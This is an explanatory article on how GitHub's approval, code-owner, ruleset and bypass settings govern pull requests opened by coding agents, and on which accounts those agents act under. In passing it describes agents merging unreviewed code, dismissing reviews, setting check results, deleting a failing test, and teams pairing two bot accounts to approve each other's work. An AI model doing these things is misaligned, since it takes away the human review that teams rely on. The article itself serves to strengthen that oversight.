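# Repository controls for pull requests written by coding agents: approvals, code owners, workflow holds and bot identities

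## How hosting platforms decide whether a pull request may merge

GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps and Bitbucket are code hosting platforms, which store a software project's files and the history of changes to them. The stored project is a repository. Each saved change is a commit, and a named line of commits is a branch. Most teams build and release from one branch, usually called main, and do their daily work on others. To get that work into main, a developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commits on one branch (the head branch) into another (the base branch). GitLab calls this a merge request. Each pull request has its own page, where colleagues read the diff (the lines it would add and remove) and comment or approve.

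An organization can set conditions on the base branch, and the platform then blocks the merge until the pull request meets them. The most familiar condition is approval by someone other than the author. Platforms built these conditions for teams in which people wrote the code and other people reviewed it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run commands and open pull requests with little supervision, now work in the same repositories. Some use their own accounts, others use the account of the person who started them, and a few also approve or merge changes.

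Telling an agent not to merge is a weak safeguard. 德田 (2026), *GitHubのルールセットで「意図しないマージ」を防ぐ* (roughly, "Preventing unintended merges with GitHub's rulesets"), a guide for web developers, notes that an agent with GitHub's command-line tool can merge a pull request or overwrite a branch's history, and that instructions don't guarantee it won't. The guide treats it as ordinary for an agent to delete a failing test and report having done so. It recommends enforcing limits through the platform's settings. That seems right, but the protection then depends heavily on what those settings check.

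### One pull request and its accounts

Ana, a developer, asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in her company's invoicing code. The repository requires one approval before a pull request can merge into main. The agent commits a fix to a new branch, pushes the branch (uploads it to the platform) and opens a pull request. Automated tests start. Ana's colleague Ben reads the diff and asks for a missing test case. The agent pushes a second commit, Ben approves, and Ana or Ben presses the merge button.

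GitHub can tell apart five roles in this sequence. One is the author, the account that opened the pull request. Under a fixed restriction stated in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors "cannot approve their own pull requests".

The author of a commit is a much less reliable record. GitHub links a commit to a user by matching the email address in the commit's header with an address on the user's account, as GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains. The address comes from the Git settings on the machine where the commit was made, so an agent working on Ana's laptop will put Ana's name on its commits unless someone has configured it otherwise. The link gives the named user no access to the repository, and GitHub's approval conditions do not depend on it.

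In one case, the merge rules depend on the last pusher, the account that uploaded the most recent commits. This account may differ from the one that opened the pull request, for example if Ben adds a commit to the agent's branch.

An approver is an account that submits an approving review. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone who can read a repository may comment on a pull request, approve it or request changes. GitHub counts only approvals from accounts with write permission toward a merge, so on a public project, an approval from an account without that permission appears on the page but isn't counted.

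An account that can approve a pull request may lack permission to merge it. Claerhout (2026), in *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)*, describes an automated workflow that could approve pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating outside software libraries, but failed to merge them. Merging counts as a push, and the branch accepted pushes only from a short list of accounts. The workflow had tried to turn on auto-merge, a feature that has GitHub merge a pull request once it meets every requirement. GitHub performs such a merge on behalf of the account that turned the feature on. A developer could therefore enable auto-merge in the morning and appear as the merger when a colleague's approval triggers the merge that evening, with nobody looking at the page at the time.

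All five roles belong to accounts. According to its guide to account types, GitHub attributes every action to the user account that took it and intends those accounts for humans, but it also lets people create "machine users" to automate work. A person may hold several personal accounts, though GitHub suggests combining them. Software can also act as an installed app with its own permissions. Since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer can also be the approver if an administrator allows it (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

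Requesting the change gives Ana none of the five roles. GitHub has a special rule about requesters for its own agent, but the general conditions don't consider who asked for a change. If another company's agent opens the pull request under its own account, Ana may approve it like any other colleague.

### Branch protection rules and rulesets

GitHub has two systems for setting merge conditions, both still in use. The older one, the branch protection rule, covers one branch or every branch whose name matches a pattern. Only one such rule can apply to a branch at a time, and GitHub's *About protected branches* says that where several match, "it can be difficult to know which rule will apply".

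The newer system is the ruleset, a named list of rules. A repository can have up to 75 rulesets, and an organization on a suitable paid plan can add rulesets that cover many repositories. Several rulesets can apply to the same branch, and none has priority over another. GitHub combines them with any branch protection rule for that branch and enforces the stricter version where two of them set the same condition differently. In an example from GitHub's *About rulesets*, one ruleset requires signed commits and three reviews, while an older branch protection rule on the same branch requires a linear history and two reviews. A pull request into that branch then needs signed commits, a linear history and three reviews.

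A new ruleset can therefore tighten the conditions on a branch but never loosen them. A security team can require an approval in every repository by setting that rule for the whole organization, and a laxer rule in Ana's repository will not override it. Rulesets are also easier to inspect, because anyone who can read the repository can see which ones are active. An auditor therefore does not need administrator access. Administrators can also switch a ruleset off without deleting it.

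### What an approval has to satisfy

Most of the conditions below exist in both systems. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* shows that a team can require every change to go through a pull request without requiring anyone to approve it. In a repository with only that rule, Ana's agent could open and merge a pull request unaided if its account had write permission, and the history would still look orderly.

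An administrator can set the number of approvals a pull request needs before it can merge. Ana and Ben's repository requires one. Under this rule, if Ben chooses "Request changes", the pull request cannot merge, even if someone else approves it, until Ben approves it or somebody dismisses his review. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whose objection can block a merge. The page on protected branches mentions only people with admin permissions, while the page on approving pull requests includes anyone with write access. In a repository that has no rule requiring a pull request, the objection is informational and does not block the merge.

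Suppose Ben approves the first version of the agent's pull request, and the agent then pushes a second commit. Under the basic rule, Ben's approval still stands, even though it now covers code he has never seen. GitHub offers two optional settings to prevent this.

The stricter rule dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the state of the diff when a reviewer approves a pull request and cancels the approval if the diff later changes, so someone must approve again. The diff usually changes because of a new commit, but updating the branch from main or merging a related pull request can also change it.

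The milder setting requires someone other than the account that made the latest push to approve it, while older approvals stay in place. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, who would otherwise all have to approve again after each correction. It calls dismissing older approvals the safer choice for teams that fear someone will slip unapproved content into an approved pull request. If Ben pushes the missing test himself, another colleague has to approve that push. If the agent pushes last from its own account, any colleague with write permission can approve, including Ana unless the agent is GitHub's own.

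Even with these settings, a pull request could be merged with code that its approval did not cover. In 2023 GitHub announced three changes to what counts as an approved pull request, one of which concerned merges made by hand. Joining two branches normally produces a merge commit, and a developer who creates that commit by hand can add changes that neither branch contained. GitHub had accepted such commits as long as they named the right parent commits, which let unreviewed changes into protected branches. It now rejects a handmade merge unless its contents exactly match the merge that GitHub would have generated.

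GitHub also changed how it handles the merge base, the last commit the two branches have in common. If the merge base moves after Ben's review and brings in new changes, GitHub now treats the approval as stale. This check and the one on hand-made merges apply only if an administrator has turned on dismissal of stale approvals or required approval of the latest push.

GitHub also now counts an approval only toward the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. Previously, it combined approvals from separate pull requests if their head branches pointed to the same commit and they targeted the same base branch, so a change could enter a protected branch even though no single pull request had enough approvals. An approved pull request still cannot merge while another open pull request with the same latest commit has a pending or rejected review.

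For sensitive parts of a repository, an administrator can also require approval from a code owner, which is a person or team listed for certain paths in the CODEOWNERS file. If a path has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

### Checks that software performs

Automated tests and scans can also block a merge if they are set as required checks, which must pass first. GitHub accepts "successful", "skipped" and "neutral" as passing results, so a skipped test doesn't block the merge. By default, any person or integration with write permission can set the state of any check in the repository, and an agent's account may well have that permission. An administrator can instead name the one app whose result GitHub should accept, and GitHub then refuses to merge on a status from anyone else.

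Checks can also go out of date when the base branch changes, because two changes may each pass the tests and still break the program when combined. GitHub's strict mode requires the head branch to include the latest version of the base branch before the merge. Loose mode drops that requirement, which saves test runs but leaves that risk in place. On busy branches, a merge queue gives the same protection as strict mode without making authors update their branches. It tests each pull request combined with the latest base branch and the pull requests ahead of it in the queue.

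In September 2026, GitHub added a rule that ties a check to an exact revision. Under the rule, described in GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026), a pull request can merge only if a scan for secrets, such as access keys, has finished on the head commit (the latest commit on the proposed branch) and no alert remains open for a secret that the pull request introduced. If Ana's agent pushes again, a new scan is needed. Ben's approval is not tied to the latest version unless someone turns on one of the optional settings.

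### Removing an objection, and exemptions

Dismissing a review turns it into an ordinary comment. Whoever dismisses it must give a reason, which GitHub adds to the pull request's conversation. GitHub's *Dismissing a pull request review* describes a legitimate use, when the reviewer who asked for changes is no longer available and the pull request has since changed. But by default, anyone with write access can dismiss a review. If Ben blocks the agent's pull request, Ana can clear the block, and the permission also allows any automated account with write access to do so.

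Since 2017, organizations have been able to use branch protection to limit who can dismiss pull request reviews to chosen people or teams, or to disable dismissal altogether (GitHub, 2017). Rulesets lacked this control until 7 July 2026, when GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced that a repository's rulesets could name the users, teams and apps allowed to dismiss reviews. A team that moved from branch protection to rulesets before then, and now lets agents write to its repositories, has reason to revisit this setting. Anyone allowed to dismiss reviews can cancel approvals as well as objections.

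Every condition so far can have exemptions. Branch protection rules exempt repository administrators unless someone has ticked the box that includes them. Exemptions for automation long predate coding agents. In 2021, GitHub let administrators exempt named people and teams from pull request requirements, and its example was an automated process that changes a repository through the API. In rulesets, an exempted user, team or app is called a bypass actor. Since May 2026, a bypass actor can be a single user or service account (GitHub, 2026).

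Exemptions from merge rules differ in how much of a record they leave. An ordinary bypass is a deliberate act that produces prominent audit signals. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced another kind, for trusted high-volume automation, that "silently skips enforcement". A narrower kind, described in GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, requires the exempted account to open a pull request before it can override the rules, which leaves a record of the change. The silent kind is hard to recommend for an agent's account because it removes the evidence a team would want if the agent made a mistake.

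### Two accounts and two people

With the optional settings turned on, GitHub can establish that one account opened the pull request for the fix to the invoicing code, that a different account with write permission approved this version of it, and that the tests passed. The value of these checks as a safeguard depends on the assumption that the second account belongs to a second person who examined the change.

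Suppose that the agent belongs to an outside company and has its own account, and that Ben is on holiday. Ana, who asked for the change, approves the pull request herself. Her approval meets the requirement of one approval because her account neither opened the pull request nor made the last push, but no other person has been involved in the change. GitHub faced a version of this problem before coding agents were common. A user could get the required approval from GitHub Actions, its automation service, and merge a change that no other user had reviewed, so GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop Actions from approving pull requests.

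At least one industry standard makes the assumption explicit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software from tampering before it reaches the user, requires two-party review at its highest level for source code. SLSA's *Source* requires two or more "trusted persons" to agree to a change, and defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. These can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The standard also requires that the review cover the final revision and that an approval count only in the context in which it was given, such as one branch of one repository. GitHub's 2023 changes brought its approvals closer to these requirements.

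If the agent counts as the uploader of the invoicing fix, Ben's approval supplies only one trusted person, so Ana would also have to review the change. A rule requiring one approval does not ensure that she does. If Ana is instead the uploader and the agent is her tool, she and Ben make two. That argument has some force if Ana read the code before it went up for review, but very little if she only wrote a short instruction. The standard does not settle which reading is right. It allows an organization to give a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a standing exception from two-party review, but it defines such a robot as one whose identity and codebase nobody can influence unilaterally. It is doubtful that the agent meets this definition, since Ana's instructions shape each change even if she cannot alter the agent's own code.

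GitHub's conditions treat Ben's approval the same whether he spent an hour on the diff or four seconds, so they don't establish that he examined it. The pressure on reviewers' time is growing. GitHub's *New pull request overview page in public preview* (2026) describes a page that moves merge status and the next available actions to the top, because people now have "more and more pull requests" to review and lose time scrolling. The new layout will show Ben sooner when his approval is the only thing missing.

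## GitHub Copilot's agent: the requester's approval does not count

GitHub's rule about requesters concerns its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which it called Copilot coding agent until 2026. A developer can start the agent by assigning it an issue, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and tasks. According to Microsoft's training unit *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the agent then creates a branch, opens a draft pull request within a few seconds and pushes commits as it works. When it finishes, it requests a review from the person who gave it the task.

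If Ana assigns the invoicing bug to Copilot, the review request therefore goes to her. The ordinary conditions would let her approve the change and merge it alone. GitHub bars authors from approving their own pull requests, but the author here is the agent, and GitHub (2026) refers to pull requests "authored by bots, including Copilot cloud agent". In 2022 GitHub had addressed the reverse problem, in which the approvals came from its own automation service.

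GitHub closes the gap by treating Ana's approval much as if she had written the pull request herself.

### How the wording has changed

In mid-2025, when the agent was still in public preview, the requester could not approve its pull requests at all. For repositories with required approvals, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* stated that you "won't be able to approve pull requests that you initiated" by assigning an issue to Copilot. The rule mentioned no other way of starting the agent, so its wording did not cover a change that began with a typed prompt, though GitHub probably intended it to.

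By May 2026, the rule covered anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request. It had also become milder. Requesters could approve the pull request, but GitHub told them "your approval won't count" toward the required number of approvals.

In September 2026, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* told users that if a repository requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number". A different reviewer has to approve the pull request before it can be merged.

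Under all three versions, Ana's approval alone cannot get the fix into main. However, she can now record that she has read the code. This could help a team that follows the SLSA standard and regards the agent as the uploader, because an auditor can find approving reviews from both Ana and Ben.

The older wording still appears in some places. Microsoft says the developer who asked for the pull request "cannot approve it". GitHub's *About Copilot automations* also uses "can't approve", for pull requests that the agent opens on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub may handle these pull requests differently, or it may not have updated the page.

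The current sentence is also vaguer than the one it replaced, because it no longer identifies "you" as the person who asked for the pull request. "You" most naturally means the requester, since the preceding sentence is about Copilot finishing a task and requesting "your review". But a second person may give the agent further instructions on the same pull request, and it is unclear whether that person's approval still counts.

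The rule also leaves unclear whether the requester's approval can satisfy a code owner requirement. GitHub sets that requirement separately from the number of approvals, and the rule covers only the number. If Ana is the sole code owner of the invoicing directory and her approval doesn't satisfy the requirement, nobody can complete the pull request. A team in this position should check what happens in a test repository first.

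The wording for who must approve also changed slightly, from "someone else" in the May 2026 text to "another reviewer" in the current one. That reviewer may not be a person, because GitHub now lets administrators allow its AI reviewer to give approvals that count.

### Whose comments the agent acts on

The requester rule depends on a clear record of who requested what, and in mid-2025 that record was rather unclear. The agent considered every comment on its pull request from people with write access and decided whether to start work. GitHub warned that the agent might ignore a comment it took to be meant for somebody else. It could also make the opposite mistake. If Ben merely wondered in a comment whether the fix would work for refunds, the agent might write code to handle them.

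Since August 2025, the agent has made changes only when someone with write access mentions @copilot in a comment, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent*. GitHub said it wanted people to be able to leave notes without the agent taking them as commands. It also told requesters that others could give feedback "but you get the final say" on what the agent implements. That somewhat overstates the requester's control, since any colleague with write access can still mention @copilot.

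The change did mean that people instruct the agent deliberately. When they do, the agent adds an eyes emoji to the comment and a "Copilot has started work" event to the pull request's timeline. A team can therefore work out afterwards who directed which change, even where this doesn't affect GitHub's approval count.

### Ana and Ben's options

In the cases below, the repository requires one approval, and Ana and Ben both have write permission.

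| Case | What GitHub's documentation settles | What it leaves open | Ordinary condition that covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana requests the change and approves it | Her approval does not count, so Ben must approve | Whether her approval can satisfy a code owner requirement | None; the team can list Ben as a second code owner |
| Ana requests the change and Ben approves it | Ben's approval counts | Whether Ben has seen commits that the agent pushes after his approval | Dismissal of stale approvals |
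| Ana requests the change, adds commits herself and approves | She may push to the agent's branch, and the rule makes no exception that would let her approval count | Whether anyone else has read her commits, if Ben approved before she pushed them | Dismissal of stale approvals, or approval of the latest push by someone else |
| Ana requests the change; Ben asks the agent for a follow-up change and then approves | Anyone with write access may direct the agent | Whether Ben's approval still counts | Only a second required approval, which takes a third person |
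| A schedule starts the agent, using an automation that Ana created | GitHub attributes the pull request to Ana, who can't approve it | Whether GitHub blocks her approval or merely leaves it out of the count | One required approval, which Ben can give |

GitHub invites people to check out the agent's branch and make changes themselves, so a pull request can include commits from Ana that nobody else has reviewed. Suppose Ben approves the agent's fix on Monday, and on Tuesday Ana tidies it up, adds a line and merges. The requester rule is satisfied because the counted approval is Ben's, but only Ana has read the new line. The same thing can happen on a pull request that a person opened, and the same two optional settings prevent it.

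Ben's follow-up request is a harder case. Suppose he reads the fix, asks the agent to handle refunds as well, waits for the commit and approves. Under the May 2026 wording his approval would count, because he had not asked Copilot to create the pull request. The current wording has dropped that phrase. Neither optional setting helps much. Dismissing stale approvals requires a new approval after the new commit, but Ben can give it himself. The other setting excludes approval from whoever pushed last, which was the agent, so it does not exclude Ben's. The refund code could reach main with Ben as the only person who had requested or read it.

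GitHub could close this gap by counting Ben as a second requester, but that would leave nobody to approve in a two-person team, and Ben would have disqualified himself by doing what reviewers normally do. In ordinary review, Ana writes the code and can tell Ben that refunds work differently before she commits the change he requested. His request to Copilot bypasses her. A team can restore that check by having Ana read the follow-up commit before anyone merges. Her approval won't count, but it is a convenient way to record that she read the commit.

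### Changes that nobody asked for that day

In June 2026 GitHub introduced automations, which let a user write a prompt once and have the agent run it repeatedly. According to GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an automation can run hourly, daily or weekly, or when someone opens an issue or a pull request. One of GitHub's examples is a nightly job that looks for failing tests on main, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request.

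When an automation creates a pull request, GitHub attributes both the pull request and the pushed code to the user who created the automation. That user cannot approve the pull request, a restriction GitHub compares to the one on pull requests the user creates by hand. Ben can therefore approve what Ana's nightly job produces, but Ana cannot, even if she set it up months ago and has forgotten about it.

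Attribution works less well when one person triggers another person's automation. In August, GitHub (2026) added comments as a trigger, so an automation can start when someone posts chosen text. Automations ignore events from users without write access by default, but Ben has write access, so his comment could presumably start one of Ana's automations. GitHub would attribute the resulting pull request to Ana, who may not have known about the run, and Ben could approve it even though he started the run.

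One reasonable defence of this is that Ana wrote the prompt and therefore decided what the agent would do. But Ben may not know what she wrote, because automations are private to their creators and even the repository's administrators can't see them. GitHub also stores them outside the repository's files, so nobody reviews them through a pull request. Ben can read the prompt afterwards in the agent's session log, which is open to people with access to the repository, and he would be wise to do so before approving.

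### The case for the rule, and the complaint from small teams

The rule ensures that a second account is involved. Someone who steals Ana's login cannot use it both to ask the agent for a change and to give the one approval the repository requires. Microsoft says the rule "ensures an independent review before merge", but that claims too much, because Ben can approve without reading anything.

A second person can also help catch honest mistakes, especially mistakes in the request. Suppose Ana asks the agent to round each line of an invoice, when the tax rules require rounding only the total. If the agent implements her request correctly, Ana may read the whole diff and find that it does exactly what she wanted. Ben might ask why the code rounds each line.

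However, Ana may well be the best-informed reviewer available, because she knows the bug and did not write the code. People who reread their own code tend to see what they meant to write, so in that respect she is a better reviewer of the agent's fix than she would be of her own. That is a good reason for her to read the change, and GitHub's newer wording lets her record that she has. The case for making her the only reader is weaker, because not having written the code does not help her catch a mistake in her request.

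Small teams have a more practical objection, which predates coding agents. In the GitHub community discussion *Allow code owners to review their own PRs*, one participant called the proposal very useful for very small teams, and another noted that users had been requesting something similar since November 2017. These comments concern pull requests opened by people or their own automation, and such a thread attracts people who want the change, so it can't show how many teams have this problem with Copilot. But the objection also applies to Copilot, because GitHub treats the requester much as it treats an author.

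A two-person team has the same approval requirement with the agent as before, because Ana already needed Ben's approval for code she wrote herself. But the agent can produce more work for Ben to review. Ana can give it five tasks in an afternoon, and each then waits for Ben, who may be busy or on holiday. The team may come to see approval as a formality, and the rule would then achieve very little even though it was still being followed.

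One participant in the discussion had an automated process that opened pull requests needing a code owner's approval. Because no account could approve its own pull requests, the team ended up with two bot accounts, one to open the pull request and another to approve it. This may have been sensible for routine updates, but it let one team meet a requirement meant to involve two parties.

A developer who works alone can require a pull request and passing tests but no approvals. This is better than inventing a second reviewer because the rule then reflects how many people are involved. If an organization's ruleset requires an approval on her repository, the organization's administrators can give her the narrower exemption, which still makes her open a pull request, so that the override leaves a record.

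### Repositories and agents outside the rule

The rule changes how GitHub counts approvals, so it applies only in repositories that require them. Microsoft tells developers that Copilot's pull requests "require human approval before merge", but in a repository without that requirement, Ana can mark the agent's draft as ready for review and merge it herself. A team that has turned on the agent without checking its branch settings may wrongly assume that GitHub enforces a second review.

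The rule may also apply to other companies' agents that run inside GitHub, but this is less clear. Users can assign issues to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each of which works through its own GitHub app. Like Copilot, these agents request a review from the user who assigned the task when they finish. GitHub states that they "are subject to the same security protections, mitigations, and limitations" as its own agent, which could be read to include the requester rule.

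Relying on that reading would be risky. GitHub was already using the same sentence in May 2026, before automatic security scanning was generally available for code from Claude and Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced that release on 9 June and described the scanning as a protection that GitHub's own agent already had. The sentence about equal protections was therefore never a reliable list of which rules apply. The requester rule itself mentions only "a Copilot pull request".

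Until GitHub clarifies this, a team should assume that Ana's approval of a pull request from Claude or Codex may count. To check, Ana can ask the agent for a trivial change in a test repository that requires one approval, approve the pull request, and see whether GitHub still requires another approval.

If an outside agent has its own account, Ana's approval counts like any colleague's. If the agent uses her login, she is the author and GitHub stops her from approving. Charlie Labs, which makes the coding agent Charlie, advises customers to set up a ruleset that requires one approval from a team of every trusted human who should approve pull requests. It stresses that the customer has to configure this and that GitHub enforces it. With this ruleset, a bot's approval isn't enough, but Ana is presumably on the team, so she can still approve what she asked for.

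If the ruleset required two approvals from that team, someone besides Ana would have to approve. But the requirement would apply to every pull request into the branch, whoever wrote it. Ana would need approval from two colleagues for a pull request she wrote herself, and also for one she asked Copilot to write, because her own approval doesn't count there. With only two people, Ana and Ben couldn't merge either without hiring someone.

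## Agents that act through a person's account or a separate bot

Where GitHub's requester rule doesn't apply, whether Ana may approve an agent's pull request depends on which account opened it. The credential the agent used determines the account. This credential is usually a token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. GitHub attributes anything a program does with Ana's token to Ana.

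Five arrangements are common. The table assumes that Ana asks for a change, the repository requires one approval, and Ana and Ben both have write permission.

| Arrangement | Author | Who can approve | Name in the audit record | Permissions | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own login or token | Ana | Ben | Ana, with the type of token | Up to everything Ana may do | No extra seat |
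| A vendor's shared bot | The bot | Ana or Ben | The bot, which may stand for many agents | The vendor's choice, in repositories the customer selects | No GitHub seat, but the vendor charges for usage |
| The organization's own GitHub App | The app | Ana or Ben | The app | Chosen one by one | No seat, but someone has to set up the app and guard its key |
| A machine user account | The machine account | Ana or Ben | The machine account | Whatever access the organization grants it | A seat on a paid plan |
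| The built-in token of a GitHub Actions job | github-actions[bot] | Ana or Ben | github-actions[bot] | One repository, until the job ends | No seat, but the job uses Actions minutes |

Copilot fits the second row, except that Ana's approval doesn't count. Apart from Copilot, only the setup in the first row prevents Ana from approving code she asked for, but it also gives the least accurate record of who wrote that code.

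### What each arrangement allows and costs

An agent on Ana's laptop often uses her login because it is already there. If an administrator has exempted Ana from a ruleset, the agent is exempt too. The agent may also be able to review pull requests as Ana, so Ben's next change could receive an approval that GitHub counts as hers even though she never opened the pull request.

Ana can reduce the risk by creating a token just for the agent. The guide *Sandboxing coding agents* recommends one that works only in selected repositories and soon expires. It lets the agent change code, issues and pull requests, but only read the status of tests, so the agent can't report a failed test as passed. The agent still acts through Ana's account, so GitHub shows her as the author, and permission to write to pull requests also lets the agent review them.

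GitHub's terms of service effective from 27 April 2026 forbid people from sharing a login and make users responsible for all activity under their accounts. The section on accounts doesn't mention agents that use their owner's login. Ana's agent probably doesn't break the sharing rule, since no second person is using the login. It is less clear whether the rule allows Ben and others to send tasks to an agent that acts through Ana's account.

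Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* describes a vendor's bot, the Claude GitHub App. In Claude Tag, a product in public beta that lets people assign Claude work from a chat channel, Claude opens pull requests through the app, so the app is their author. The customer chooses which repositories the app can access, but Anthropic sets what it may do with GitHub Actions, and administrators can't change that. For example, Claude can rerun failed tests but can't approve a workflow run that is waiting for a person.

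An organization that wants to choose the permissions itself can register its own app. GitHub recommends this over a personal token for any long-lived integration. The app's tokens expire quickly, it doesn't use a seat, and it keeps working after the person who installed it leaves. An app can also act on a user's behalf, and GitHub indicates when it does. If the agent opens pull requests that way, Ana is the author again and needs Ben's approval.

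A machine user is an ordinary account that only software uses. GitHub's terms don't let bots register accounts, but a person may set one up for a machine, accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account. Each person may keep one free machine account besides a free personal one. On a paid plan, the machine account costs money, and Microsoft's *Identify supported Access Tokens* notes that the account a machine's token belongs to uses a license.

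Dashecorp, which runs several agents on small computers, used a separate machine account for each one for months before replacing the accounts with apps. It complained about paid seats, tokens that expired at bad moments, and audit entries that showed only a generic account name. The last complaint is odd because each agent already had its own account, and clearer names might have solved the problem.

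The built-in token needs the least upkeep. GitHub Actions creates one for each automated job, and an agent that runs inside the job can use it. The token expires when the job ends, which on GitHub's own machines is after six hours at most, according to GitHub. However, a single setting controls whether Actions may both create and approve pull requests. If an organization turns it on so that an agent's job can open pull requests, jobs can also approve pull requests that people wrote. Charlie Labs recommends a ruleset that requires a trusted person's approval, so that a job's approval alone isn't enough to merge.

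The choice of token also affects whether a pull request's tests can start automatically. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, they can if the pull request was opened with an app's token or a personal access token, but a person must start them if it was opened with the built-in token.

### Cursor's automations and their two possible authors

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, offers automations similar to Copilot's. According to Cursor's *Automations*, these agents can open pull requests, and a user can allow them to approve pull requests, request changes and dismiss reviews.

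In a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user described an automation that approved low-risk pull requests and assigned reviewers to riskier ones. It couldn't approve the documentation fixes and other small updates that the user's other automations had opened, which the user wanted to stop approving by hand. Cursor's staff replied that GitHub treated this as self-approval because all automations acted as cursor[bot]. They said GitHub would accept the approval from cursor[bot] if the other automations opened their pull requests under the user's own GitHub account.

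If Ana's automation opens a pull request as cursor[bot], she can approve it, but Cursor's reviewing automation can't. If her automation opens the pull request as Ana, the reviewing automation can approve it, but she can't. GitHub accepts or blocks each approval based on the author's name, even if the code is identical and the same automation reviews it. In both cases, the pull request can be approved without Ben.

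The user's aim was reasonable, since a corrected typo in the documentation may not be worth a colleague's time. But a team should decide openly whether such changes can skip a colleague's review, and here the outcome depended on which account someone had connected. A team that wants a person to approve every change can leave Cursor's approval feature off or use Charlie Labs's ruleset.

It can also be hard to predict which name will appear on a pull request. In another thread, *Cursor automation create pr as "cursor" instead of as user*, a user's private automation opened pull requests under Cursor's name, although the documentation said they would appear under the user's. Cursor's staff explained that the author depended on which token was available when the automation opened the pull request. Without a connection to the user's personal GitHub account, Cursor used its app's token, and the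 pull request listed cursor[bot] as the author. The staff agreed that the documentation was misleading.

Ana could therefore gain or lose the ability to approve her automation's work by changing a connection in Cursor's settings. The repository's rules would not change, so an administrator who checked only those rules would not notice.

In September 2026, Cursor's documentation still said that private automations opened pull requests under the user's account. By late November, the page said the author depended on the "Run as" setting. An automation that runs as its creator opens pull requests under the creator's GitHub account, and one that runs as a service account opens them as `cursor`. The page's list of identities doesn't mention the fallback, so the author shown on a real pull request is worth checking.

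The same setting also affects billing. Cursor bills the creator for an automation that runs as the creator, and the team's usage pool for one that runs as a service account. An administrator might switch an automation to a service account only to change who is billed, but the switch would also make the creator eligible to approve its pull requests.

Cursor now gives each of these automations its own service account instead of a shared one. But they all still open pull requests on GitHub as cursor, so the change doesn't distinguish them there. People also have trouble telling automations apart. In *Allow different bot names for automation*, a user asked for different names for two automations, one that writes features and one that reviews them, because both left comments as cursor[bot]. Cursor didn't support this.

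Unlike the private automation's owner, some users have wanted agents to open pull requests from another account. In *Is it possible to have agents open PRs with another GitHub account?*, ThiagoMaia1 complained that agents started from Slack always opened pull requests as if he had written them. The reply suggested giving the agent another account's credentials, but warned that this would not be strict enforcement because the agent would still need instructions to use them.

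### Developers who gave an agent its own account

A developer can use a separate account for an agent to review its work like any other contributor's. *How I’ve Solved My Agentic Identity Problem* describes how simsong, who maintains several open-source digital forensics programs, uses a separate GitHub account, @simsong-codex, for OpenAI's Codex to distinguish human code from AI code. After a vague bug report, Codex analyzed one program, listed three urgent problems and seven less urgent ones, and began opening a pull request for each fix. Copilot reviews the code first, and Codex makes the changes Copilot recommends. simsong then reads the result and decides whether to merge it.

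According to simsong, the pull requests "are almost always perfect", and when the maintainer objects, Codex either fixes the code or explains why the objection is wrong. This is one person's impression, without counts. The separate account has a practical benefit, because it lets simsong formally approve the agent's pull requests as well as object to them. In a repository that requires one approval, simsong's would be enough. However, GitHub's terms make whoever set up the machine account responsible for what it does, so if simsong set it up, one person would be responsible for both accounts.

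*Agent Identity for Git Commits* (Poehnelt, 2026) gives attribution and access control as reasons for a separate bot account. Agents' work is hard to pick out later if the commits carry the developer's name. A bot account can be limited to write access on a few repositories, so a mistake does less damage. Poehnelt also says that teams can set different review rules for bots and people, but GitHub's required approvals don't make that distinction, because they apply to a branch regardless of who opened the pull request. A team would have to add it separately, for example with a required check based on the pull request's author.

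Poehnelt's agents learn which account to use from a file of instructions. Poehnelt admits that the "proper" solution is to run them where they can't reach the developer's credentials, "but who has time for that?!" The weakness of relying on the file is that an agent may ignore or misread it and still find Ana's login on her laptop.

emlautarom1, in *Isolated agent identities for Git and GitHub*, warns about the same problem and goes further to prevent it. This engineer created a personal GitHub App for agents, with permission to edit code, issues and pull requests but not to perform destructive actions such as deleting issues, even where the engineer could. GitHub labels its activity as a bot's. On the engineer's machine, GitHub's command-line tool fails unless the agent supplies the app's token, so forgetting the instructions produces an error instead of an action under the engineer's name.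 The engineer still advises a sandbox (an isolated environment) or hiding the personal credentials. The guide estimates the setup at about 25 minutes and reports good results at work. That is cheap for one developer, though each app also has a private key that someone must protect.

A reviewing agent may need fewer permissions than one that writes code. In *Added openwrt-ai github account*, Paul D (2026) replies to Hauke Mehrtens, a developer of the router operating system OpenWrt, who had announced a separate account for AI reviews. Mehrtens had put the account in the project's group of reviewers and intended it to have no special permissions. If that group has no write access, an approval from the account doesn't count. The setup didn't work at first, and Mehrtens planned to go back to a personal account to try again. Developers may give up a separate identity when a personal account is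 more convenient.

### Co-author lines and signed commits

A bot's name on a commit shows that software wrote the code but not who asked for it. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each Copilot commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as the co-author. The commit message links to the log of the agent's session. A reviewer who wonders why the agent rounds every line of an invoice can open the log and may find that the co-author asked for it.

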